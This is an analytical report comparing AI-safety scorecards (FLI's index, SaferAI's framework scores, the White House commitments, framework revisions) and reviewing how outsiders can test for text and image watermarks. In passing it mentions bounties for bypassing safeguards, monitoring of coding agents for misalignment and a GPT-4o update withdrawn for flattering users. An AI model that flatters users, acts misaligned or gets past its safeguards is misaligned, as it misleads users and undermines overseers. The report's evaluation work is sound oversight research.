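| Outcomes | 6 | Results on four sets of safety benchmarks, serious incidents, treatment of past whistleblowers |

The procedures are the most useful part of the index for finding out which practices developers use. According to the grading sheets for Risk Assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published tests for dangerous capabilities in the models that FLI assessed. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral published none, and Z.ai gave only a score on a public cybersecurity benchmark, without connecting it to any assessment of risk. FLI found no sign that any of the nine developers had commissioned outsiders to check its safety evaluations.

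Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, are easier to confirm because companies usually publish the terms. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new way to get past its safeguards against harmful biology questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar bypass on GPT-5.5. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, including cases in which a model takes harmful actions. xAI's bounty programme excludes the behaviour of its models. Of the other four companies, FLI found a public programme only at Meta.

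In its summary, FLI praises Meta for bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but its grading sheet describes a bounty programme limited to privacy and security problems. Readers who want to know about a practice should check the sheet as well as the summary.

Many of the 23 procedural indicators concern what a company has written down. The four on safety frameworks, which use criteria from the non-profit SaferAI, assess published policies. Two others assess whistleblowing policies, which the panel could also compare with the companies' conduct. It found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. For example, the reviewers cited a non-disparagement agreement that Meta had enforced.

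A company's public positions are poor evidence of its safety practices. The superintelligence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, but whether a company endorses that ban doesn't show which safeguards it uses. Answering FLI's survey is more relevant because the answers may contain facts about practice, but the indicator gives companies credit for responding rather than for the practices they report.

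Seven of the eight indicators on positions belong to Information Sharing, which has ten indicators. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, each would account for one sixtieth of the overall score, and the seven together for about 12%. Moving from F to A+ on one indicator would add about 0.07 points, which is small but more than twice the change that lost OpenAI its C+. Reviewers may give these indicators far more weight, or none.

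### What companies answered about testing and internal use

FLI changed its questions about outside testing for the 2026 survey. It now asks companies to describe their relationship with each evaluator, including financial and governance ties and whether the evaluator depends on the company commercially. The table summarises the grading sheets for the five companies that responded, drawing on both the survey and system cards.

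| Company and model | Outside testers | Greatest access described | Tests complete before broad internal use? | Financial ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Pre-release versions, with the full chain of thought for tests of misalignment | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, US CAISI and individual red-teamers | A version without safety training or filters | No | None with UK AISI or US CAISI; offers payment to all testers |
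| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | A version with its filters switched off | Not specified | Pays testers for their time |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and Scale AI | A version without safety training or filters | Yes | Not specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | n/a | n/a | n/a |

UK AISI is the government institute introduced earlier, and CAISI is its American counterpart. Most of the other testers are private organisations that specialise in areas such as deception, biology or cybersecurity.

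The type of access affects what a test can find. Switching off the filters leaves the model's refusal training in place, so Google's testers may have seen refusals where a determined attacker would eventually get an answer. OpenAI and Meta gave at least some testers a version with neither filters nor refusal training. At OpenAI and Google, the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release was only between two and three weeks.

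OpenAI gave the most detailed answers about independence. It reported no governance ties with six evaluators: the two government institutes, Irregular, Apollo Research, SecureBio and METR, a research organisation that did not test GPT-5.5 directly. Of these, it named only the two institutes and METR as having no financial ties to OpenAI and no commercial dependence on it. OpenAI and Google both say they never make payment conditional on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but a tester who hopes for another contract may still hesitate to embarrass a client.

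Meta's entry shows how easily a company can leave the new question unanswered. The sheet lists Scale AI among Meta's outside testers and records the financial ties as unspecified, but FLI describes Scale AI as "Meta-backed" in the same appendix's evidence on military contracts.

Developers also control much of what the public learns from these tests. Anthropic can review and redact an evaluator's findings before publication. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish pre-release results, but they may publish freely about tests they later run on the released model. OpenAI and Google have the final say on how their own documents describe the findings.

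OpenAI's most revealing answer was that its outside tests ended only after staff had begun using the model widely inside the company, so any danger the testers found would already have been present there. Meta said its outside tests were complete before broad internal use. FLI wrongly states in its analysis that only OpenAI disclosed this timing, and so gives Meta no credit for the better answer.

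An admission like OpenAI's is strong evidence because a company has little reason to make one unless it is true. Z.ai's statement that it commissioned no outside tests deserves similar trust. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have said nothing in public about outside testing. All three have an F in Risk Assessment, as does Z.ai, so the grade does not show whether a company has confirmed that it commissioned no outside tests or has not commented.

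The sheets contain less information about the companies' internal use of models. Anthropic describes a system for monitoring internal use and says the system's coverage has improved since Opus 4.6. OpenAI re-ran samples of its coding agents' internal work to look for misaligned behaviour. It found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than earlier models but saw no evidence of severe problems. Anthropic's framework for complying with the new laws applies mainly to models it releases, and the company is still developing its procedures for some internal uses.

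The survey also asked how companies would respond to an emergency. OpenAI said it could quickly withdraw a model worldwide or restrict functions such as tool use. Outsiders could see that it had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much.

Alibaba Cloud's entry contains a more specific answer, although the company did not respond to the survey. The answer describes a round-the-clock duty roster, at least one live emergency drill, and a successful test of withdrawing a model, including from internal use. It may belong to Z.ai, which did respond and whose emergency arrangements FLI praises. The reviewers received the full appendix, so some may have credited the wrong company.

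### What FLI cannot check

FLI says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It calls this a significant limitation, given the stakes. It also says it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies decide what to disclose.

Some practices are therefore missing from the index. FLI doesn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish enough about it. The indicator for dangerous-capability tests covers only publicly released models, because too little is known about internal ones. In the sheet, FLI credits the three Chinese companies for watermarking because a national standard requires it, though this is stronger evidence that they must watermark than that they do.

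The reviewers treated missing evidence differently. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. All three received an F. When little is known about a company, the absence of scandals may mean that it behaves well, or that no journalist or employee has exposed its misconduct.

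A company's grade may also combine evidence about several models. For xAI, the sheets use Grok 4.1 for dangerous-capability tests, Grok 4.2 for watermarking and Grok 4.3 for benchmark results. This is hard to avoid when companies release models every few months, but it means the overall score doesn't describe the safeguards on any single product.

### Objections to expert grading

FLI campaigns on the risks of AI, so it is not a neutral publisher. It also chooses the companies, indicators, reviewers and published comments. When the 2026 edition came out, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios reported. Some reviewers hold similar views. In a comment on FLI's website, for example, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans scandalous.

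FLI answers that it selected the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it leaves the grading to them. It also publishes the evidence they used, so readers can find the mistakes described above. Many experts hold strong views about AI risk, and such views are not a conflict of interest in the usual sense.

Such views probably affect the level of the grades more than the order of the companies. A stricter panel would give everyone lower grades, so the fact that nobody scored above C+ depends heavily on who was grading. The order changes little if we drop the two domains most likely to reflect FLI's own priorities, Existential Safety and Information Sharing. Averaging the letter grades for the other four moves Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, which had led it by only 0.01 points, and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

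A more serious problem is that reviewers choose their own weights. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about a company and still give it different grades if one cares most about outside testing and the other about internal testing. The Stanford team reports how often its two scorers agreed, but FLI doesn't publish the spread of grades or the number of reviewers in each domain.

Small changes in score from one edition to the next mean very little, because a single reviewer could cause them. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and one became stricter by a full letter, every company's score would fall by roughly 0.14 points, unless it was already close to zero. That is more than the change since winter for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Alibaba Cloud, and the effect would be larger with fewer reviewers per domain. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too big to explain this way,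 and a generally stricter reviewer can't explain why Meta rose.

A good argument for giving experts this freedom is that a checklist gives the same credit for a trivial disclosure as for an important one, as the Transparency Index does with organisation charts. An expert can see that a long list of outside testers matters less if they finish after the company is already using the model widely. FLI could keep that advantage and answer much of the objection by publishing the range of grades in each domain without the reviewers' names.

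Some domains also combine very different things, which publishing the range would not fix. Current Harms includes benchmark results, watermarking, privacy, lawsuits over suicides and contracts with armed forces. Meta got a D- in that domain, although no results were available for its model on any of the four sets of benchmarks. The reviewers' comments on Meta mention its record on child safety, including a $375 million penalty in New Mexico. That record matters to the public, but readers can learn little from it about which safeguards Meta applies to its current model.

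The grade definitions add to the confusion. To earn an A in Risk Assessment, a company needs comprehensive tests, independent review, and an assessment that shows "no serious harm potential". The first two requirements concern the company's procedures, but the third depends largely on what the model can do. A developer that thoroughly tested a very capable model and honestly reported that it was dangerous would miss the A, while one that ran the same tests on a weak model could earn it.

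## Scoring written commitments against the best peer

FLI's reviewers graded documents, conduct and public positions together. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored only the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The median company scored 18%, while the peer ceiling was 54%. No other published figure measures so directly how far typical written commitments fall short of the best ones. The 54% and the scores below come from the paper's 2026 revision. Another version puts the ceiling at 51%.

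### How the ceiling works

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements trigger action. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks the decision.

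A framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A firm promise, such as "we will", scores higher than a discretionary one, such as "we may consider". Weighted averages then combine the scores. For example, the score for security measures depends 60% on how precisely a company defines them and 40% on its evidence that they are sufficient. Amazon has 90% for precision and 50% for evidence, so its score is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%.

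The ceiling uses the same weights but takes the best score on each criterion, whichever company achieved it:

peer ceiling = sum over all criteria of (weight × highest score of any company)

An invented case with three companies and two equally weighted criteria shows how this differs from an ordinary ranking.

| Company | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 40 |
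| B | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Best peer on each criterion | 80 | 60 | 70 |

The median score is 30. The best real company scores only 40, but the ceiling is 70 because A and B are each good at something the other ignores.

### What the frameworks scored

| Company | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
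| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
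| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The median covers only companies that published a framework. Six others, including Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), signed the Seoul commitments but had not published one when SaferAI scored the companies. Counting those six as zeros would lower the median to 13.5%.

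Governance has the widest gap, 55 points, because several companies have one strong arrangement that few others share. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scores 90% for a management committee on AI risk, while 10 of the other 11 companies score 10% or less. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each score 90% for oversight by a board committee, and no other company scores above 25%. Anthropic is the only company that describes in detail an executive responsible for these risks.

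Risk analysis has the smallest gap, 22 points, mainly because its ceiling is so low. Companies tend to set thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". None commits to a number for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

SaferAI suggests that the two gaps have different causes. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could copy them now. But perhaps nobody yet knows how to calculate an acceptable level of risk for a frontier model. This is plausible, and if so, a wide gap can be better news than a narrow one, because it shows that at least one company has found something worth copying.

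### Why 54% is only a rough guide

Scoring errors tend to inflate the highest of 12 scores. Suppose all 12 frameworks deserve 25% on some criterion, and the scorers rate 80% of frameworks correctly, 10% a step too high, at 50%, and 10% a step too low, at 10%. The median will nearly always be 25%. But the chance that at least one framework gets 50% is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, so the ceiling will average about 43%. That is about 18 points above the median, even though all the frameworks deserve the same score.

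SaferAI's error rate is unknown. One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the scores. Their review should catch many mistakes, but it is not the same as two people scoring everything independently, as the Stanford team did. SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 scores.

The ceiling also depends on how finely the rubric divides a framework. Anthropic's framework scores highest as a whole, at 34%. Taking the best company's score in each of the four dimensions gives 37.5%. Doing the same for each of the 13 groups of criteria in the study's tables gives about 43%, and doing it for each of the 65 criteria gives 54%. A rubric with 200 criteria might well have produced a higher figure from the same documents.

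The best practices from different frameworks may be incompatible. Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee, while Anthropic's gives it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Each framework has a top score on some governance criterion, but no company could adopt both arrangements as written. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta also set the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI points out that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to keep their promises, which makes it easier for them to publish an ambitious document.

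The ceiling understates what is possible because it leaves out every practice that no company has adopted. All 12 companies score 0% on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, so the imagined best company also scores 0%, although such a promise would take one sentence to write. The ceiling also leaves out practices that a company has abandoned. OpenAI's first framework described a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk, but its current one does not, and the ceiling for finding unknown risks is now 10%.

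The ceiling doesn't depend much on any single company. This matters most for G42, because SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Recalculated from the published scores and weights, the ceiling would be about 52% without G42 and about 51% without Anthropic.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company could reach 54% with a well-written document that its engineers ignore. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI also gives credit for having a threshold or an auditor without judging whether the threshold is low enough or the auditor competent.

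### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess whether companies acted on their promises. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments cover red-teaming, information sharing, the security of model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, marking AI-made content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on society's greatest challenges.

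The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. A company earns a point if it has published enough to show that it did what the indicator describes. They searched for evidence up to the end of 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple last with 13%. The average was 53%. The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Early signatories generally scored higher. Apple had less than six months between signing and the cut-off date, so its score partly reflects a late start.

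On six of the eight commitments, at least one company has full marks. The security of model weights is by far the weakest area, with an average score of 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, have no points for it. The average implies that the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) have a combined eight points out of a possible 15. This study is probably the source of the ranking in the *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update, which also puts weight security last.

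If so, that ranking partly reflects what companies disclose. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company that secured its model weights well but said nothing about it would score zero without breaking any promise. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models of their own, and Wang and colleagues argue that the commitment is a poor fit for them. The low scores do show that the public can't confirm whether companies keep the security promise, which is a fair criticism of how the White House designed it.

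The original wording was also a problem because a company could keep its promise without doing anything if it never released a model the promise covered. The first seven signatories promised to apply the commitments to models more powerful than any then available, and the next eight promised to apply them to models more powerful than their own best.

The peer ceiling is at least 83% on this rubric, since OpenAI alone scored that, and 54% on SaferAI's. The difference is weak evidence about whether companies are better at acting than at promising, because this rubric counts any published sign of a practice, while SaferAI's uses nuclear safety standards.

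### When the best peer retreats

A benchmark based on the best current commitments falls when a leading company weakens its own. If company A in the invented case revises its framework and its score on the first criterion falls from 80 to 40, the median drops from 30 to 20 and the ceiling from 70 to 50. The gap between them narrows from 40 points to 30, so the typical company looks closer to best practice even though no company has improved.

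Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known real example. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer includes the commitment to pause unilaterally. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the changes were meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*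 gives another reason. An executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. SaferAI credits Anthropic with explaining its reasoning at length. These views are compatible, because a good explanation lets readers see and debate what changed but doesn't restore the pause commitment for anyone who relied on it.

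SaferAI scored version 2.2, from May 2025, so its results don't reflect the loss of the pause commitment in version 3.0. Under its published weights, the criterion on halting development counts for 3.25% of the overall score. Anthropic had 50% on it, so falling to zero would lower its overall score by only 1.6 points. The peer ceiling wouldn't change, because OpenAI, Meta and xAI also had 50%. Other parts of version 3.0 could raise or lower Anthropic's score, but a reader who followed only the ceiling could miss the most widely discussed retreat in any safety framework.

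Two other companies revised their frameworks during SaferAI's assessment, and it scored both versions of each. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the final version, from August, xAI says only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded those thresholds in tests of its hacking abilities, and the final version left them out. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 gave a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and named the internal councils that would review decisions. Version 3.0 omits the figure and the names, and allows the company to weigh the risk of a release against what competitors have already released.

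These examples could be unrepresentative. Zhu (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Silent Revision*, collecting every public framework version he could find from the same 12 developers and tracing 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. He found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them.

Zhu also checked whether developers disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. They did not disclose 64% of the changes that affected what a commitment required. This strict count includes cases in which the developer mentioned a commitment but not how it had changed; without them, the figure is 30%. Developers were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%). xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the address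 or version number, so two people could have different texts with the same name.

An AI model from Anthropic's Claude family did most of the coding. Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, but no second person checked the coding independently. Repeated runs of the model agreed well with each other, but they could share a bias. Under the coding rules, a change that made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another counted as a weakening. All commitments also count equally, so a company that replaced ten vague promises with five precise ones would appear to be backing away from its commitments. Even so, 75% is far enough from half that coding errors alone are unlikely to explain it.

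A redline, a copy of the new text with every change marked, solves much of the problem. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between April and the end of May 2026, each with a redline, but it lists no redline for version 3.0, which changed far more. Zhu compared versions 3.0 and 3.1 and found five substantive changes among 61 commitments. The redline marks all five, while a reader with only the changelog and version history would have missed two of them under the strict standard.

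The law now gives developers a reason to maintain these documents, but not necessarily to strengthen them. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and to publish any materially modified version within 30 days with a justification. Neither California nor the European Union requires developers to list what changed. California can also fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by keeping its commitments or by making fewer of them.

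### Do the scorecards agree?

Eight companies appear in both the 2025 Transparency Index and FLI's summer 2026 index. SaferAI scored five of them.

| Company | Transparency Index (rank) | FLI (rank) | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 (1) | 2.66 (1) | 34% |
| Google | 41 (2) | 2.01 (3) | 20% |
| OpenAI | 35 (3) | 2.28 (2) | 33% |
| DeepSeek | 32 (4) | 0.47 (7) | Not scored |
| Meta | 31 (5) | 1.32 (4) | 21% |
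| Alibaba | 26 (6) | 0.87 (5) | Not scored |
| Mistral | 18 (7) | 0.33 (8) | Not scored |
| xAI | 14 (8) | 0.65 (6) | 16% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With *d* as the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* as the number of companies:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 18 ÷ (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79

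Two random rankings of eight companies would match this closely less than once in 40 tries. But most of the agreement comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which take the top three places in both rankings. Among the other five companies, the correlation is only 0.2. DeepSeek accounts for half of the total disagreement, and without it the correlation among the other seven companies would be 0.93. It publishes a fair amount about how it builds its models but very little about testing them for danger.

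For the five companies that SaferAI also scored, its ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with FLI's and 0.7 with the Transparency Index's. Adding Amazon, which FLI didn't score, lowers the 0.7 to 0.54. With so few companies, swapping two of them can change the correlation a lot. Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point in SaferAI's scores, and if the two swapped places, SaferAI's ranking would be identical to FLI's.

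The scorecards are also not independent of each other. All three draw on documents the companies wrote about themselves, and FLI uses SaferAI's criteria for its indicators on safety frameworks. A company with a large policy staff and a habit of publishing will do well on all of them, whatever its engineers do. The scores would likely correlate highly even if none of the scorecards measured practice.

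The indices also cover different periods. The Transparency Index scored models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, while FLI's evidence runs to June 2026 and covers their successors. SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework when it still included the pause commitment, and FLI's reviewers graded the company after that commitment was gone. These differences in timing could hide agreement or create it by accident, but they seem to matter little between the Transparency Index and FLI's index. For the seven companies that FLI also graded in December 2025, the correlation with the Transparency Index is 0.71 using the December scores and 0.75 using the summer scores.

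We learn more about particular companies where the scorecards disagree. Meta is slightly ahead of Google DeepMind on written commitments but behind it on both other scorecards. SaferAI says this lead is because Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, while Google DeepMind relies on phrases like "if deemed necessary". Yet Meta published almost nothing about the risks and safeguards of Llama 4, a model it released in the same year as the framework, and earned only one of the ten points for those disclosures in the Transparency Index.

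## Testing products for a technique that leaves a trace

The scorecards depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. Outsiders can come closest to testing the product itself with watermarking, but companies usually don't share the tool that makes it easy to test text for a watermark.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token. In a "red-green" watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary counts as green at that step. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. Suppose two tokens each have a 50% probability and only one is green. With δ = 2, the green token's probability rises to e² ÷ (e² + 1), or about 88%. Adding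 δ has little effect when one token is already almost certain.

The green list keeps changing, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the length of the text and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. If γ is a quarter, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A text with 80 has a *z* of about 4.9, and fewer than one in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

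Google has marked text in its Gemini consumer products since 2024 with a scheme called SynthID-Text. The model draws several candidate tokens, a key assigns each one a number, and a knockout tournament that favours higher numbers selects the token to use. A detector with the key averages the numbers over the whole text.

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) measured how well watermark detection works on two open-weight models, using the published code and a known key. They set the detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked texts. It caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On computer code it did little better than chance, because code leaves the model few choices and the samples were short. At least a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The researchers used a simple detector,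 so a company's own detector may do better.

A detector that misses 61% of short watermarked passages is a poor way to judge one student's essay, but someone testing a developer's product can generate as much text as they like. With ten independent passages of 200 tokens, the chance that the detector flags at least one is about 99% if the product has the watermark and about 10% if it doesn't.

But few outsiders have a detector. Google offers one to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers through a waiting list. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would mark their text with a method based on SynthID-Text. According to FIU News' *Will Claude's new AI "watermark" keep us all honest?*, only a few organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and some researchers, can use Anthropic's detector. Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and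 You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that, as of 20 November, most people still couldn't test a text for Claude's mark.

Companies have some reason to be cautious about sharing detectors, since anyone with one could keep editing a text until the detector no longer flagged it. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that some schemes let anyone check for a mark with a public key without letting them forge it.

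### Finding a watermark without the key

An outsider without the key can detect some watermarks by querying a model repeatedly. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for each of three families of watermarking schemes. The tests use only prompts and the model's answers.

To test for red-green schemes, the researchers asked the model to complete a sentence with a random fruit from a list of four. The sentence starts with a phrase such as "I bought", followed by a repeated digit. An unmarked model may choose one fruit more often than the others, but the digit should have little effect on its choice. In a marked model, the digit helps determine the green list, so it can shift the choice of fruit in the same way whichever verb comes before it. The researchers combined ten openings with nine digits and collected 100 answers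 for each pair. They shuffled the results 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a consistent pattern.

The second family uses the key to fix the random numbers with which the model draws its tokens. The key has a limited number of starting points, and the same prompt with the same starting point always gives the same answer. The researchers therefore sent one prompt, "This is the story of", 1,000 times. An unmarked model should give about 1,000 different answers. A key with 256 starting points would give about 251:

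256 × (1 − (1 − 1/256)¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 251

Schemes in the third family switch the watermark off when the preceding tokens repeat a recent sequence. This test compares the model's choices after fresh text with its choices after repeated text. The two should be the same if there is no watermark.

The tests were mostly reliable on seven open models with known watermarks. Each test typically came back positive only when the model used a scheme from the family it was designed to detect, though the red-green test missed the watermark in two of eight settings on one model, Qwen2-7B. Each test cost less than $3 at OpenAI's November 2024 prices.

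Gloaguen and colleagues then tried all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no watermark. The strongest of the nine results had a p-value of 0.135, meaning that an unmarked model would produce a pattern at least that strong 13.5% of the time, above the usual cut-off of 5%. The researchers drew no conclusion about whether the three models had watermarks.

Google introduced SynthID-Text after the first version of this study, so the researchers added a test for it. A slightly adjusted version of their red-green test clearly detected the scheme on Gemma-7B, an open-weight model from Google. They found no sign of it in Gemini 1.5 Flash when they used the interface for software developers (the API). This agreed with Google's account that it marked text in the Gemini app and on the website. The researchers did not test the website because that would have required entering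 the prompts by hand.

Claude now looks like a better candidate for such a test. According to *Claude Watermark*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, the mark also covers text from Anthropic's API and from the cloud services that resell Claude. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no public tool can test the deployed systems. They are right about testing the mark's strength and Anthropic's key management, but they may be too pessimistic about testing whether a mark exists, since Gloaguen and colleagues detected the same type of scheme without a key.

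The fruit test would probably need changes first. Its answers are only a few words long, and The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?* describes the mark as applying to texts longer than 200 tokens.

### What a negative result means

A tester may find no watermark for at least four reasons. The first is that the developer doesn't use one. OpenAI, for example, built a text watermark but had not released it by June 2026, citing concerns about tampering and about stigma for people who write in a second language.

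A second explanation is that the product uses a scheme the test can't find. Gloaguen and colleagues test for only three families of schemes, and a developer can also make a known scheme harder to detect. When the researchers randomly switched off one scheme of the second family for 5% of tokens, their test no longer found the version with 2,048 starting points.

A developer may also watermark only some products or some kinds of text. A test of only the Gemini API in late 2024 would have missed the best-known text watermark in use. Nemecek and colleagues note that developers have good reason to turn the watermark off for predictable text such as code, and that none discloses whether it does.

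Finally, the product may have added a mark that was later lost. Light edits leave much of a text watermark intact, but translating the text or paraphrasing it with another model can remove it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, add that even ordinary edits weaken the statistical evidence. Testers can avoid this problem by taking text straight from the product, but that isn't possible with text found online.

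For these reasons, a negative result should usually shift our view only moderately. Suppose a test never gives false alarms, but can detect a watermark in the tested product for only half of the developers that use watermarks. If we start with a 50% probability that a developer uses a watermark, a negative result lowers it to about 33%. A clear positive result would establish that the product uses a watermark, but not how much of the developer's output has it.

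### An audit of 50 image generators

Images are easier to test, because some developers publish their detectors and many marks are text stored in the file. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) used both kinds of evidence to audit 50 image generators.

The researchers chose ten companies that offer free tools based on their own models, and 30 other generators from the top results for "AI image generation" on Google and in Apple's App Store. The last ten came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Five were the most downloaded image models with a built-in test window, and five were trending apps.

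The researchers made at least two images with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's or, if the system rejected that, of a flood in Maastricht. They inspected the files, ran the available detectors, and read the documentation and any public code. They counted a system as having a machine-readable mark if they detected one or the provider stated in its documentation that the system used one.

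| Type of system | Systems | With a machine-readable mark | Of these, marked only some images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Another company's model, named | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Underlying model not named | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 5 |

The study describes the 19 systems, or 38%, as having adequate watermarking, which is generous. Eleven of them had no invisible watermark and relied on metadata, the descriptive text stored alongside the image. Four of these eleven also added a digital fingerprint that can help identify the image. Metadata is easy to delete, and social media platforms often strip it automatically. Only three systems, DreamStudio, Gemini and ChatBox, had an invisible watermark that wasn't limited to some of their images.

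Six of the eight systems with invisible watermarks had not disclosed them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found these marks with a public detector for the watermarking software that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use in their open models. The app makers may not have known their images were marked, and a survey of company statements would have missed all six.

Many other apps built on models from the same two companies had no detectable mark, and neither did the five models tested through Hugging Face's test window. When a model developer says it uses watermarks, we therefore can't assume that products other companies build on its models have them.

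Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems put one on their images, but five of these let users avoid it by ticking a box or paying. The study's 8% figure for deepfake labelling refers to the other four systems.

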